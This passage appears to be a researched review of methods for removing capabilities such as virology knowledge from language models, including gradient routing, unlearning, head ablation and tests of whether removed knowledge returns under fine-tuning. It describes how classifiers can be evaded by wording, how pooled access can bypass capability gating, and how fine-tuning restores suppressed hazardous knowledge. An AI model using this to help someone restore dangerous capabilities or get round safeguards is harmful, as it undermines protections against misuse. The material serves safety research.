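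Larger models still know more about the removed subjects in absolute terms, Roland and colleagues say in their blog post, even though the ratio falls. At 5 billion parameters, a ratio of 0.42 corresponds to an ordinary model of that size after roughly 42 billion tokens of training, more than twice what the 800-million-parameter model was trained on in total. The absolute level matters more for safety, because a larger model could help with something dangerous that a smaller one could not, even if it has fallen further behind its unrestricted version.

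### The odd retain value at 5 billion parameters

Taken at face value, the retain ratio of 1.51 means that the largest GRAM model was as good at virology as an ordinary model trained about 50% longer. The researchers traced the ratio to a change in how they used gradient accumulation.

Below 5 billion parameters, GRAM, LoRA and the filtered models used uniform accumulation, which applies the same rule to every small batch in a step, while the ordinary models mixed different kinds of text within a step. Uniform accumulation made GRAM worse at the retained domains, so the researchers trained on those domains three or four times as often. At 5 billion parameters they switched every method to mixed steps but did not reduce the extra domain training, and the GRAM model learned more virology than they had intended. They expect that with suitable settings its retain ratio would be close to those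 of filtering (1.01) and LoRA (1.05).

A single test at 200 million parameters, without the extra domain training, supports this account. Mixed steps raised GRAM's retain ratio from 0.75 to 1.11 and left its forget ratio at about 0.7. The researchers suspect that core text had diluted the updates to the modules. Dilution can't be the whole explanation, because an ordinary model with no modules also improved on the four domains, from 0.76 to 1.00.

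The filtered models below 5 billion parameters had the same disadvantage and no extra domain training to offset it, which probably explains part of their low retain ratio of 0.82 in the main comparison. The forget ratios hardly changed in the test, so the finding that removal gets stronger with model size is better supported than any ranking of the methods on retained domains.

### Different capabilities for different users

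A company that runs a GRAM model on its own servers could choose which modules each customer can use, and could also grant partial access to a module. With the 800-million-parameter model, the researchers multiplied a module's output by a number between 0 and 1. As they raised the number, performance on the module's domain rose steadily to about the level of the ordinary model, and core performance stayed the same. Nobody has yet shown what a user could do with partial access to a virology module.

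Companies currently rely on vetting, refusals and classifiers. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its classifiers redirected questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model (Toohey, *Anthropic's most powerful model comes with a kill switch aimed at you*, 2026). Anthropic said this happened in under 5% of sessions and that the filters sometimes caught harmless requests. A classifier screens every question, and a cleverly worded one may get past it. Wording matters much less when a module is off, because the model lacks the knowledge the module held.

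Switching modules per customer has its own weaknesses. *Capability-Gated Language Models*, a 2026 paper on controlling access within one set of weights, notes that users who pool their outputs can together reach every capability that any one of them is allowed to use. A user can also supply the missing knowledge to the model. A reader of the forum post by Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues asked whether GRAM would remain useful once models could learn continually or work out missing knowledge for themselves. The reply was that the same question applies to filtering, that a company can monitor what users feed its model, and that reading millions of tokens of virology each time is expensive. Monitoring can work while the model runs on a company's servers, but not once anyone can download the weights.

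For a public release, the developer would delete the modules and publish the rest. In a July 2026 statement on open-weights models, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, listed modular training among methods that may be promising. A press release by AE Studio (2026) then claimed that one model trained this way had matched multiple separately trained models "at every scale evaluated". The scaling runs support a narrower claim, since they include only one filtered model at each size.

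*Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) argues against giving authorized users extra weights, because withholding part of a model undermines the purpose of an open release, and distributing the missing parts securely becomes impractical as models and access levels multiply. It Instead proposes short keys that rearrange weights already in the published model. For comparison, each module in the 5-billion-parameter GRAM model has 351 million weights, or about 700 megabytes at two bytes per weight. *No More, No Less* (Rauba, Seputis and colleagues, 2026) aims to control access without retraining, by limiting how much of a network's computation each request can use.

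### Obstacles to practical use

Virology may overlap too much with ordinary biology for a developer to remove it without also removing some of that biology. Filtering has the same problem, so making GRAM's results closer to those of filtering can't solve it.

The GRAM models also all lack the later training that teaches a language model to follow instructions and refuse requests. Roland and colleagues do not know whether such training would strengthen or erode the separation. For instance, if the training examples included questions about viruses and updated the shared weights, some knowledge of virology could return to those weights. Developers would also have to decide which modules to switch on during this training and check that the model behaves well in every configuration they offer.

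The method also requires more engineering. A company would need labels for its training text before the run begins, a training program that can freeze different weights for different batches, and servers that can run several configurations at once. Details of the program can easily change the results, as the difficulties with gradient accumulation show. The researchers say developers of the largest models may prefer to avoid this complexity.

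Finally, the experiments measure only loss, not whether the models can plan an experiment, find a security flaw or write a working Lisp program. Loss generally predicts task performance well, but loss averaged over research papers gives little weight to the few facts that might matter most to someone building a weapon.

As of October 2026, no independent group appears to have repeated the GRAM experiments. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies gradient routing to larger models, with 8 billion parameters for reinforcement learning and 32 billion for supervised fine-tuning. But it trains adapters to isolate unwanted behavior during fine-tuning, so it doesn't test whether knowledge from pretraining stays in its module when models are this large. Anthropic says GRAM has not been used in any of its production models and that the company is "not sure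 it ever will be."

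## Cutting capabilities out of models trained without a partition

Every partitioned method requires the developer to choose before training what to remove. Adapters on a filtered model avoid the partition, but the developer still has to filter the data first. If each capability were already confined to a small part of an ordinary model's network, neither the partition nor the filtering would be necessary. The developer could train as usual, then find that part and delete it.

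### Searching for the units behind a memorized story

Ghosal and colleagues tested this idea in their early experiment, in which memorized children's stories were harder to cut out of a finished model than memorized random strings. They searched for units to remove using pruning and integrated gradients. Pruning trains a mask over the hidden units, with a penalty on its size, to find the units that matter most for the memorized text. Integrated gradients scores each unit by raising the units' activations from zero to their normal values in 16 steps and adding up the gradients along the way. The researchers then switched off the highest-scoring share of units in every layer, varied that share, and recorded how much the loss rose on the memorized text and on new stories.

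Pruning worked poorly on both the random strings and the stories. Integrated gradients did less general damage, but succeeded only on the random strings. On the stories, deleting memorization sinks gave a better tradeoff than either method. The stories may have been harder because the model had no separate stage in which it memorized, as its losses on repeated and new stories fell together during training.

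The paper's theorem gives a deeper reason why cutting a memorized text out of a model damages its performance on other texts. Suppose a model must raise its output by 1 on a single text to memorize it. It could put a weight of 1 on a feature that no other text has. If the text also has four ordinary features, each with a value of 1, the model could instead raise the weight on each of them by 0.25. Both changes produce the right output, but their squares add up to 1 for the private feature and only 0.25 for the four ordinary ones. Earlier work showed that gradient descent with very small steps, from a suitable starting point, brings a two-layer linear network to the solution with the smallest sum of squares. Training therefore tends to reuse ordinary features, and deleting the parts of the model that carry them worsens its performance on every other text that relies on them.

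The theorem is narrower than this intuition. It assumes that a solution using ordinary features can still fit all the other texts, although changing those weights would normally disturb the fit to some of them. It also rules out only a perfectly clean separation, not a nearly clean one. The experiment is better evidence about real models, but it covered only the hidden units of MLPs and used only two techniques.

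### Deleting five attention heads

Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, searched attention heads instead and had much more success. They studied six already trained models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. One of these, Llama 3.1 8B, has 1,024 heads, so testing every head for each of five choices would take 5,120 evaluations. The researchers switched off random groups of heads, often in as few as 100 evaluations, and used a regression to estimate each head's effect. The regression assumes that only a few heads matter and that their effects roughly add up. They then set the output of the top five heads to zero.

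| Ability | Drop in accuracy on a test of it (points) | Drop on general benchmarks (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Math word problems | 23 to 61 | 0.2 to 1.3 |
| Writing short programs | 7 to 49 | 0.7 to 3.7 |
| Swearing | 22 to 80 | 0.1 to 1.5 |
| Rhyming | 17 to 33 | 0.5 to 3.6 |

The ranges cover the six models. Deleting the heads also lowered scores on other tests of the same ability. In Llama 3.1 8B, deleting the heads found with word problems lowered accuracy on plain arithmetic by 60 points. The researchers kept a few "universal" heads that many abilities depend on, because deleting even one of them could lower scores on the general benchmarks by 38 points.

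These results show that an ordinary model can depend on a few small parts for a skill, but not that the skill is stored in them. The model performed poorly when it kept the task-specific heads but had most of the others switched off, so much of the computation happens elsewhere. Two heads account for most of the drop in math performance in Llama 3.1 8B, and an earlier study had found that one tends to attend to the first number in a sum and the other to the second. Without these heads, the model may be unable to bring the numbers together, even if the parts that add them are intact.

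Hazardous knowledge was harder to remove. On WMDP, the heads for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity in Llama 3.1 8B overlapped, and no search method lowered scores by much. In the two smaller Llama models, deleting one head reduced WMDP scores to chance. It also reduced scores to chance on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on many ordinary subjects, but left other general benchmarks intact. Bair and colleagues conclude that these models probably use a shared head to answer multiple-choice questions about knowledge. A developer who looked only at the WMDP score might therefore think the hazardous knowledge was gone when the model had mainly lost its ability to answer multiple-choice questions.

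### Small edits spread across the network

A capability may also not be confined to anything as small as an attention head. In *SCALPEL*, Fu, Duan and Cai (2026) look for a small change across many weight matrices. They add LoRA matrices of rank 2, so the change to each weight matrix is built from only two pairs of vectors. They train the added matrices to bring the probabilities of a right and a wrong answer closer together. For example, the two answers might be "bonjour" and "adios" as the French for "hello". A penalty limits the added matrices' effect on general text.

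In a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, this lowered accuracy by 0.20 on translation, 0.21 on common sense, 0.28 on moral reasoning, 0.20 on analogies and 0.43 on identifying who receives something in a sentence. Perplexity (the exponential of the loss) on general text was 11.1 before and between 11.1 and 11.2 afterward. The average score on 24 varied tasks went from 0.50 to between 0.47 and 0.50. The method also lowered the accuracy of five other models on common sense by 0.10 to 0.38.

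The side effects are impressively small, but removal was tested on few questions. Each task had 200 to 400 examples, only a tenth of them for testing, so a drop of 0.20 in accuracy is four to eight questions. The results also varied oddly with the rank. On common sense, accuracy fell by 0.21 at rank 2 but by only 0.03 at ranks 1, 4 and 8. Removal was generally weaker at higher ranks. This must come from training or chance, because a rank-8 edit can do anything a rank-2 edit can, but Fu and colleagues take it as a sign that capabilities occupy few dimensions.

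The edit also keeps the original weights frozen and adds matrices to them, so subtracting those matrices would restore the capability exactly. Someone with only the merged weights could try to restore it through training.

### Zeroing one weight in 50,000

Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) report a still smaller cut for memorized text in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*. They used the Pythia models, whose developers published the training data and many intermediate versions. For each of 64 memorized sequences, they estimated how much training on the sequence had lowered its loss through changes to each weight. They then set the weights with the largest contributions to zero, except in the embeddings, where doing so damaged ordinary prediction as much as recall of the memorized text.

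A sequence counted as memorized if the model, given its first 32 tokens, reproduced the next 32 exactly. In the 1-billion-parameter model, zeroing about one weight in 5,000 stopped nearly all of this recitation, even with estimates from early in training. With later estimates, one in 50,000 was enough. The smaller interventions changed loss on other sequences by less than 0.1, while the largest ones broke the model. In every model they tested up to 2.8 billion parameters, the researchers found a number of weights to zero that worked. In models of up to 1 billion, changing a single attention head could also stop the recitation.

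A rise of 0.1 in loss can still be significant. If the ordinary loss were 2.5, the rise would be 4%, which corresponds to a compute penalty of about 32% with the β of 0.1 used in earlier examples. SGTM's penalty on general topics was about 5%. The actual rise may have been far below 0.1, but the limit alone doesn't establish that the cut did little damage.

The test for memorization is also very easy to fail, since one wrong token out of 32 is enough. When Eichin and colleagues tested unedited models on sequences that earlier researchers had listed as memorized, 10% to 20% of the sequences failed, probably because of tiny numerical differences between computers. Ghosal and colleagues instead measured the loss, which also detects memories that make the right word more likely but not the top choice. The two studies therefore conflict less than they seem to, because stopping a model from reciting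 a text may require changing very few weights, while removing everything it learned from the text may require changing many more.

The location of the deleted weights fits this reading. Training on the memorized sequences affected the MLPs most, but most of the weights the researchers zeroed were in attention. Zeroing them may have blocked a route by which the model recalls the text, while leaving much of what it stored about the text in other weights. Eichin and colleagues say the effects of the deletion on robustness and other predictions remain unclear.

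### Making a model fail and keeping it from relearning

None of these three studies of finished models includes a relearning test among its main experiments. Bair and colleagues omit one because they damage the model to locate a skill and do not claim to remove it reliably. Fu and colleagues also present their edits mainly as a tool for studying how models work. But a developer who wanted to publish a model's weights would need to know how quickly someone could restore the capabilities these cuts removed.

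Relearning might be quick. In the discussion of their forum post, Cloud and colleagues pointed out that the smallest change that makes a model fail at a task may be quite different from the smallest change that prevents it from relearning the task. All three searches look for small changes of the first kind. For example, if an arithmetic head only brings numbers together, fine-tuning might train another head to do so, and the rest of the skill would still be in place. A few hundred steps of training on math problems would test this prediction.

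### Moving unwanted knowledge into new neurons

A developer could also try to create a removable region after training. Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025), in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, do this to repair models that have learned from corrupted data, when someone has found only part of the corruption. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Add new units, with random weights, to the finished network.
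2. Train the original network to get the known corrupted examples wrong, using NPO, until its accuracy on them falls below a set level. This step uses no other data, and it damages the model in general.
3. Train the enlarged network on all the data to repair that damage. The known corrupted examples all switch on the same set of new units, while every other example has its own random set. NPO continues to push the corruption out of the original network.
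4. Delete the new units.

The second step is necessary because further training does not by itself move existing knowledge into a new unit. In the MLP with four hidden units, suppose ordinary training has already given units 1 to 3 outgoing weights of 1. On the forget text, the output is 3 and the right word has a probability of 0.95. The developer then adds unit 4 with an outgoing weight of 0 and trains only that unit on the text. Little error is left to correct, so the gradient is only about −0.05 and unit 4 learns almost nothing. Deleting it leaves the probability at 0.95. This is absorption with the roles reversed. If the developer first reduces the outgoing weights of units 1 to 3 to 0, the gradient for unit 4 is −0.5, as it was in the untrained network.

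The training data still contains corrupted examples that nobody has found. During the repair, the new units learn these examples so that the original network doesn't learn them again.

Schoepf and colleagues tested the procedure only on image classifiers. They trained a small convolutional network to sort photographs into ten classes and a vision transformer to recognize digits in photographs of house numbers. In each case they corrupted 1,000 training images in one of three ways: by giving them random wrong labels, by swapping the labels of two classes, or by adding a visual trigger that the model learned to associate with one class. They then revealed between 10% and 100% of the corrupted images to each method. These are the averages for the convolutional network:

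| Method | Corrupted images classified correctly | Clean test images classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 35% | 90% |
| Retraining without the known corrupted images | 54% | 90% |
| Potion | 49% | 53% |
| NPO alone | 65% | 88% |
| REM without redirection | 77% | 90% |
| REM | 81% | 91% |

REM does best, and it beats retraining from scratch because a retrained model learns the undiscovered corruption again. But the new units contribute little to this result. Without redirection, the procedure still reaches 77% on the corrupted images, and the 4-point difference is only modestly larger than the uncertainty in the two averages. On these figures, most of the improvement over NPO alone comes from repairing the network while NPO continues, although Schoepf and colleagues call redirection essential.

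Potion searches a finished network for weights unusually important to the forget set and weakens them. A reader of the gradient-routing forum post had proposed it as a check on whether routing was needed. Potion worked well on the visual trigger but ruined the classifier when the corrupted images had nothing in common. Schoepf and colleagues think that a network stores a shared pattern such as a trigger in a few places but spreads unrelated errors throughout. Virology has many shared patterns, which might help such a search, but unlike a trigger's pattern, they also appear in the rest of biology.

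That difference limits what a developer of language models can learn from REM. A wrong label is a small error in an otherwise useful classifier, and the clean images teach the right answer. Training has reinforced a capability many times, however, and there is no correct version of it to restore.

### The failed attempt with Expand, Route, Ablate

The nearest evidence for language models comes from Cloud and colleagues, who tried several ways of fine-tuning a finished model with Expand, Route, Ablate. None worked, which did not surprise them. They thought a model settles on certain ways of representing concepts during training, after which it seems too late to separate them, but they allowed that they might only lack imagination. They gave no details of the attempts, so their report is weak evidence about what a better procedure could do.

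The four-unit example suggests one obstacle, which is that blocking the original units from learning more does not remove what they have already learned. The experiment with new weights in Intern-S2 showed the same pattern, because the model kept about three quarters of its above-chance WMDP score after those weights were deleted. Expand, Route, Ablate can also reverse the learning of the original units, which resembles REM's removal step, but reversing it strongly enough to erase an established capability would probably damage others that use the same units.

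### Removal from less entangled models

If entanglement is the obstacle, post-hoc removal should do less damage in a model whose subjects are better separated. Wybitul and colleagues tested this with their six Wikipedia models, which differ in the share of training steps that used SGTM, from none to all. They grouped the SGTM steps at the end of training because even a few scattered through the run would have strongly separated biology through absorption. The unlearning methods used no information about how each model was trained.

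They used three such methods. Weighted gradient ascent raises the loss on biology, concentrating on the tokens the model predicts most confidently, while training on other text. Weight divergence regularization trains on the other text alone and pushes all the weights away from their starting values. RMU changed the MLPs in three of the 16 layers. The comparison is the damage to general subjects once each model's loss on biology had risen by 0.4:

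| Method | Damage in the ordinary model, relative to the least entangled models | How consistent the pattern was |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | About 4 times | Clear gap between models with up to 40% SGTM and those with 60% or more |
| RMU | About 4 times | The model with 20% SGTM did as well as the least entangled ones |
| Weight divergence regularization | About 1.3 times | Margins of error overlap |

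None of the methods tried to protect medicine, chemistry or earth science. In these subjects, gradient ascent again did about four times as much damage to the ordinary model. Weight divergence also damaged the ordinary model more, but the margins of error overlapped. With RMU, neither model was clearly damaged more.

The study supports the idea that entanglement makes it harder to remove a capability without collateral damage, and it tests this more directly than earlier work that varied the data or the unlearning method. But SGTM changes more than entanglement, as Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge. It also concentrates biology in a few units and weakens the model's knowledge of it. In the original SGTM experiment, the full model had a compute penalty of 85% on biology even before deletion. The least entangled models here probably had much less biology to lose, and raising the loss by 0.4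 without collateral damage may be easier when it starts higher. Comparing models that are equally good at biology but differ in entanglement would separate these explanations.

The practical benefit also depends on the method. RMU damaged general subjects about a hundred times less than weight divergence did, so reducing that damage fourfold makes little difference. Gradient ascent could benefit more, but a developer would have to use SGTM for more than half of the training run to get the full effect, and would then already have a region they could delete instead. The study did not test whether biology was harder to relearn in the less entangled models.

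## Whether the removed capability is gone or only suppressed

A model that predicts biology text badly after an ablation may have lost its knowledge of biology, or it may still have that knowledge in a form it can no longer use. Its loss on biology text can be the same in both cases. The difference matters most when a developer publishes the weights, because anyone can then train the model further, and a little training may restore suppressed knowledge.

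### Three meanings of "gone"

In the weakest sense, a capability is gone if the model fails when asked to use it. Post-hoc unlearning often achieves this, but a model that fails on one kind of question may succeed on another, or after a few steps of fine-tuning.

In the strongest sense, a capability is gone if nobody can restore it by training. No method can be expected to meet this standard, because a network that learned virology from a set of papers can learn it again from the same papers. Even a model trained on data perfectly filtered to exclude those papers would fail, since it could learn virology from them later.

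By a fair standard, the ablated model should need as much training to regain the capability as a filtered model, which never saw the forget set. If the filtered model needs 300 steps and an unlearned one needs 40, something from the forget set must have survived the unlearning. If an ablated model needs 400 steps, it is probably just a weaker model that learns more slowly, since it can't know less of the forget set than a model that never saw it. The two models should therefore be about equally good at other subjects before the test begins.

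### Training on some facts to recover others

This comparison requires a filtered model, which for a large commercial model would mean a second training run. Without a filtered model, the number of steps a model takes to relearn is hard to interpret, because nobody knows how many it would have taken if the knowledge had been absent. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, devised a test that avoids this problem.

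They start from a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Imagine that it had been founded in 1949 instead, and that a model had trained on text with that date and then gone through the same unlearning. If the unlearning works, the weights should not differ in any predictable way between the two cases. In symbols,

I(U(θ), Y) = 0,

where Y is the answer to the question, θ stands for the weights before unlearning and U(θ) for the weights afterward. I is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The definition only makes sense for facts that a model can't guess from its other knowledge.

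Nobody can calculate this quantity for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack. They collect facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and apply an unlearning method to all of them. They then fine-tune the model on some of the facts and test it on the others. The fine-tuning can't teach the model the facts in the test, so if the model now answers correctly, its knowledge of them must have survived the unlearning.

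Suppose a model stores each of ten facts as a number, either 3 or −3, whose sign determines which of two answers the model favors. One shared weight g multiplies all ten numbers. At first g is 1, and each right answer has a probability of 0.95. One unlearning method sets all ten numbers to 0, which leaves the model guessing. Another keeps the numbers but lowers g to 0.1, which reduces the probability of each right answer to 0.57, only slightly better than guessing.

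An attacker then fine-tunes each model on eight of the facts. In the model with the low g, raising g reduces the loss on all eight, so training pushes g back toward 1. The two remaining facts return to 0.95 too, although the attacker never trained on them. In the model whose numbers are 0, raising g has no effect on those two facts, because any multiple of 0 is 0.

Deeb and Roger mainly tested Llama 3 8B. Their datasets were questions about the years of 20th-century events, MMLU questions from subjects with little in common, and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. For each dataset, they fine-tuned on 628 questions and tested on 157. The three unlearning methods were RMU, training on wrong answers, and gradient difference, which raises the loss on the forget set while lowering it on other text. They set the strength of each method so that accuracy on retained material fell by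 no more than 5%.

RMU and gradient difference clearly lowered the models' accuracy, and training on wrong answers lowered it less. Fine-tuning reversed most of the damage. Afterward, every unlearned model had at least 88% of the accuracy of the original model given the same fine-tuning. That figure includes lucky guesses, which give 25% accuracy on four-option questions. If the original model scored 70%, the unlearned one would score about 62% and keep roughly 81% of the original's accuracy above chance, so correcting for guesses hardly changes the conclusion. Even when the researchers strengthened RMU on the event years until accuracy on retained material fell to 25%, fine-tuning still recovered much of what RMU had hidden.

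They first checked that fine-tuning on some facts doesn't teach others. They invented a list of names and birth years that the model had never seen and fine-tuned it on part of the list. Its accuracy on the rest was at most 31.2%, not far above chance. They then checked that the test can detect hidden facts. They taught a model the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it reached 98% accuracy, and then applied unlearning only to the second half, which left the facts in the first half. Accuracy on the target birthdays fell to 35%, but fine-tuning on some of them quickly raised accuracy on the others to 83%.

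When a model had learned the birthdays through ordinary fine-tuning, however, two of the three unlearning methods seemed to remove them, and the attack recovered less than 35% of the original accuracy. The third method, RMU, failed again. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes superficial changes that are easy to undo. They tried only one such dataset, but the result is a reason to distrust tests of unlearning on facts that researchers have just added to a model. Tests of SGTM and GRAM avoid this weakness because the forget set is part of the models' original training data.

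The attack can show that knowledge survived, but its failure doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. If each fact in the small example had its own hiding weight, fine-tuning on eight facts would leave the other two hidden. The method also works only for separate facts, because a skill such as programming is hard to divide into two parts so that practicing one doesn't improve the other.

### How long the SGTM model took to relearn biology

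Shilov and colleagues had trained filtered models of the same size, so they could compare relearning directly. They fine-tuned all the weights of each model on equal amounts of biology and other text, with about 260,000 biology tokens in each step. They recorded how long each model took to reach the biology loss of the ordinary model, which had trained on everything:

| Model | Steps | Biology tokens |
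|---|---|---|
| SGTM, after ablation | 350 | 92 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Ordinary model after RMU | 50 | 13 million |

RMU had mostly suppressed the knowledge, consistent with Deeb and Roger's results. Shilov and colleagues also applied RMU lightly, for 250 steps with four texts per batch, and changed only the MLPs in three of the model's 16 blocks. A more thorough post-hoc method might have lasted longer than 50 steps.

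The SGTM model, by contrast, had no advantage over models that had never trained on the biology articles. The 25-step gap between the weak filter and the other two is probably too small to matter, because all the figures are multiples of 25, which suggests that the researchers measured the loss every 25 steps.

The ablated and strictly filtered models needed 92 million tokens of biology to catch up, about half of the roughly 190 million tokens from articles labeled as biology that the ordinary model was trained on. That is plausible for models that had already learned English and some neighboring science but had to learn most of biology. However, the 350 steps this took are less than 4% of the 9,689 steps in the original training, so anyone who had the weights and enough biology text could restore the capability with a small fraction of the original compute.

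### The same test at equal general ability

The SGTM model was somewhat worse than the filtered models on general topics, and that alone might make it relearn biology more slowly. To control for this, the researchers repeated the fine-tuning on earlier checkpoints of the filtered models, from when each was about as good on general topics as the finished SGTM model. They used step 8,500 for the weakly filtered model and step 8,000 for the strictly filtered one.

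The SGTM model now took about as long as the weakly filtered model to reach the target. Its biology loss stayed above that of the strictly filtered model for only the first 100 steps or so. Shilov and colleagues conclude that general weakness can't fully explain why the SGTM model was slow to relearn. They suggest that the method interferes with relearning in some structural way, but the simpler explanation that the model lacks the knowledge and has to learn it is enough.

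The SGTM model began the run with a higher biology loss than the weakly filtered one, but its loss fell faster at first, and then the two models improved at the same pace. The researchers take the quick early recovery as a sign that SGTM had removed some of the biology knowledge only superficially.

This helps to explain why SGTM had a higher compute penalty on biology than the weak filter directly after ablation (99% compared with 95%). If absorption had caused the difference by keeping more biology out of the shared weights, the SGTM model should have taken longer to relearn biology than the weakly filtered model, which trained on the same unlabeled articles without any protection. It did not take longer when the models were compared at equal general ability, so much of the extra loss was probably suppression or damage that a little training could repair.

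The time needed to reach one target is a coarse measure that might miss a small amount of absorbed biology. Still, the test suggests that SGTM removed biology about as durably as a filter that used the same labels. It shows no clear sign that SGTM removed more, so it supports a more modest claim than the losses do.

### Which words became harder to predict

Different changes in a model's predictions can produce the same average loss. Suppose a text has 100 tokens, each with a loss of 3. The average rises to 3.5 if the loss on every token rises by 0.5, but also if it rises by 10 on five tokens and stays the same on the rest. In the second case, the model might have stopped producing a few words while keeping nearly everything else it knew about the subject.

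Shilov and colleagues ruled out the possibility that only a few tokens caused SGTM's high loss on biology by plotting the losses of individual tokens in the biology test articles, after the usual calibration. Compared with filtering, SGTM had more tokens with moderately high losses and no long tail of extreme ones, so the model had become worse at predicting many tokens. The plot doesn't show which tokens these were, so they might include ordinary words that the ablation had made harder to predict.

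Per-token losses can't distinguish removal from suppression, because both can affect the same words. In the three example sentences from Roland and colleagues, the affected words were mainly specialist terms, and switching the GRAM module back on brought their losses down to nearly the level of the ordinary model. This seems consistent with a loss of specialist knowledge, but the same pattern appeared in the model treated with MaxEnt, and fine-tuning reversed most of MaxEnt's effect.

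### Relearning after the deletion of a GRAM module

For the children's stories, Roland and colleagues fine-tuned each model for 75 steps on 128 sequences from each removed topic. These are the forget ratios before and after:

| Method | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Branching with full fine-tuning | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Branching with LoRA | 0.69 | 0.77 |
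| MaxEnt | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| DEMix | 0.26 | 0.30 |

The filtered models show how much a model with no earlier training on a topic can learn from 128 sequences. Their ratio rose by 0.09, and so did GRAM's. The MaxEnt model rose by 0.14 and ended at 0.98, almost level with the ordinary model. The same few sequences can't have taught it so much more about the topics than they taught the filtered models, so it must have kept much of that knowledge all along. (DEMix stayed at the bottom because it was bad at predicting stories of every kind.)

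GRAM passes the fair test here, but recovery was also surprisingly easy. If all 48 topics are about equally common, each has around 42,000 stories, and 128 sequences are a tiny fraction of that. Yet training on them closed about half of the gap between removed and retained topics, both for GRAM and for filtering. A model can learn most of what is in a children's story about aliens from a few examples, so these stories are a poor guide to how long it would take to relearn a technical subject.

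The researchers also fine-tuned the models from their tests of auxiliary spread, the setting that controls how often topic text trains the shared weights. Fine-tuning raised the forget ratio from 0.69 to 0.78 in the model whose shared weights never trained on topic text, and from 0.89 to 0.97 in the model whose shared weights always did. The two models recovered by about the same amount, although the second model's shared weights had learned much more about the removed topics. If that extra knowledge had been hidden, fine-tuning should have raised the second model's ratio by more, but the knowledge already showed in its ratio of 0.89 before fine-tuning. In these small models, at least, the forget ratio directly after ablation seems to be a good guide to what the shared weights still contain.

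Results were similar with more topics. As the number of modules grew from 4 to 20, the forget ratio ranged from 0.65 to 0.74 before fine-tuning and from about 0.71 to 0.84 afterward. Removed topics remained below retained ones, but these runs included no filtered models for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the recovery was new learning.

The researchers trained the 800-million-parameter models on 512 sequences from each removed domain, or about half a million tokens. They made up to 200 passes over this sample and kept the version with the lowest loss on other text from the domain. The sample came from GRAM's own training data, which makes the test suitably strict, because text the model was originally trained on should be good at reviving any traces it left.

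Roland and colleagues report that GRAM resisted this fine-tuning about as well as filtering did and much better than MaxEnt. MaxEnt's forget ratio was low at first, but fine-tuning reversed most of the effect. A low ratio directly after unlearning may therefore reflect suppression rather than removal.

### The same sample for models of every size

In the scaling runs, Roland and colleagues fine-tuned every model on the same half-million tokens from each removed domain. Fine-tuning raised the forget ratio considerably in small models, but as model size increased, the ratio after fine-tuning approached the ratio before it. This held for GRAM, LoRA adapters and filtering.

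It would be easy to conclude that larger models are harder to retrain, but the larger models had also read far more text about each domain in the first place. The sample therefore shrank in comparison:

| Parameters | Tokens per domain in the training data | Sample as a share of them |
|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 2.4 million | 22% |
| 800 million | 40 million | 1.3% |
| 5 billion | 249 million | 0.2% |

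The attacker's text, as a fraction of the text the ordinary model was trained on, was about a hundred times smaller for the largest model than for the smallest. Roland and colleagues say this makes the trend expected. They say the test represents an attacker with limited means, and they expect that someone with much more data or computing power could partly restore the capability even in a filtered model.

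Half a million tokens is probably no more than 100 research papers, and a serious attacker would use more. Attacking the largest model with the same relative budget as the smallest would take about 54 million tokens per domain. The scaling runs don't show how well any of the three methods would withstand an attack of that size.

A small fine-tuning sample is less of a problem for telling removal from suppression, because suppressed knowledge tends to return quickly. GRAM stayed close to filtering at every model size after fine-tuning, which is the more valuable result. But the scaling runs did not include MaxEnt or any other post-hoc method, so it is uncertain whether half a million tokens would expose suppressed knowledge in a 5-billion-parameter model.

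Routing is supposed to have its greatest advantage when some labels are missing, but the relearning tests mostly omit that case. Roland and colleagues describe no relearning test for the models trained with half of the labels missing, and Shilov and colleagues ran none on the models trained on unlabeled Spanish. In both cases, the shared weights may hold traces of the unlabeled text that are easy to revive. The tree experiment did combine missing labels with retraining, but general damage could explain the routed model's small advantage there.

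### Raising a module's output from zero to one

The experiment on partial access, in which Roland and colleagues raised a module's output gradually, also bears on where the knowledge is stored. If t is the number that multiplies the module's output, each layer computes

output = core MLP + t × module

The module has no effect at strength t = 0 and works as it did in training at t = 1. At full strength, the virology module gave a compute ratio of 0.98 on its domain, compared with 0.95 for a LoRA adapter tested the same way.

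The researchers see the steady return of the capability as a sign that it is located in the module. The result shows that adding the module is enough to restore the capability, but the knowledge could still be stored elsewhere. In the example with ten stored facts, raising g from 0.1 to 1 also restores every answer gradually, even though g contains none of the facts. A module might likewise give the model access to knowledge stored in the shared weights.

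The LoRA adapter's base model never trained on the labeled virology papers, so anything learned from those papers must be in the adapter. The adapter's performance rose in much the same way as the GRAM module's, which suggests that the module also stores the knowledge. The relearning tests are better evidence, because the ablated model should have recovered faster than the filtered one if the shared weights had kept the knowledge.

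### What filtering itself withstands

If an ablated model is about as hard to retrain as a filtered one, a developer can expect ablation to withstand retraining only about as well as filtering does. EleutherAI tested filtering on models with 6.9 billion parameters, trained on 550 billion tokens with and without text related to biological threats. It attacked the models by fine-tuning them on a collection of biology papers for two passes, or 305 million tokens in all, which took about 17 hours on two high-end processors.

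The filtered models still resisted after roughly 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, whereas earlier safeguards added after training had typically failed within a few hundred. Filtering also lasted far longer than circuit breaking, a post-hoc method that scrambles a model's internal representations of harmful text. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text taught the filtered models nothing about biological threats, but it quickly undid circuit breaking. A user could therefore accidentally undo a suppression method while adapting the model to a harmless task.

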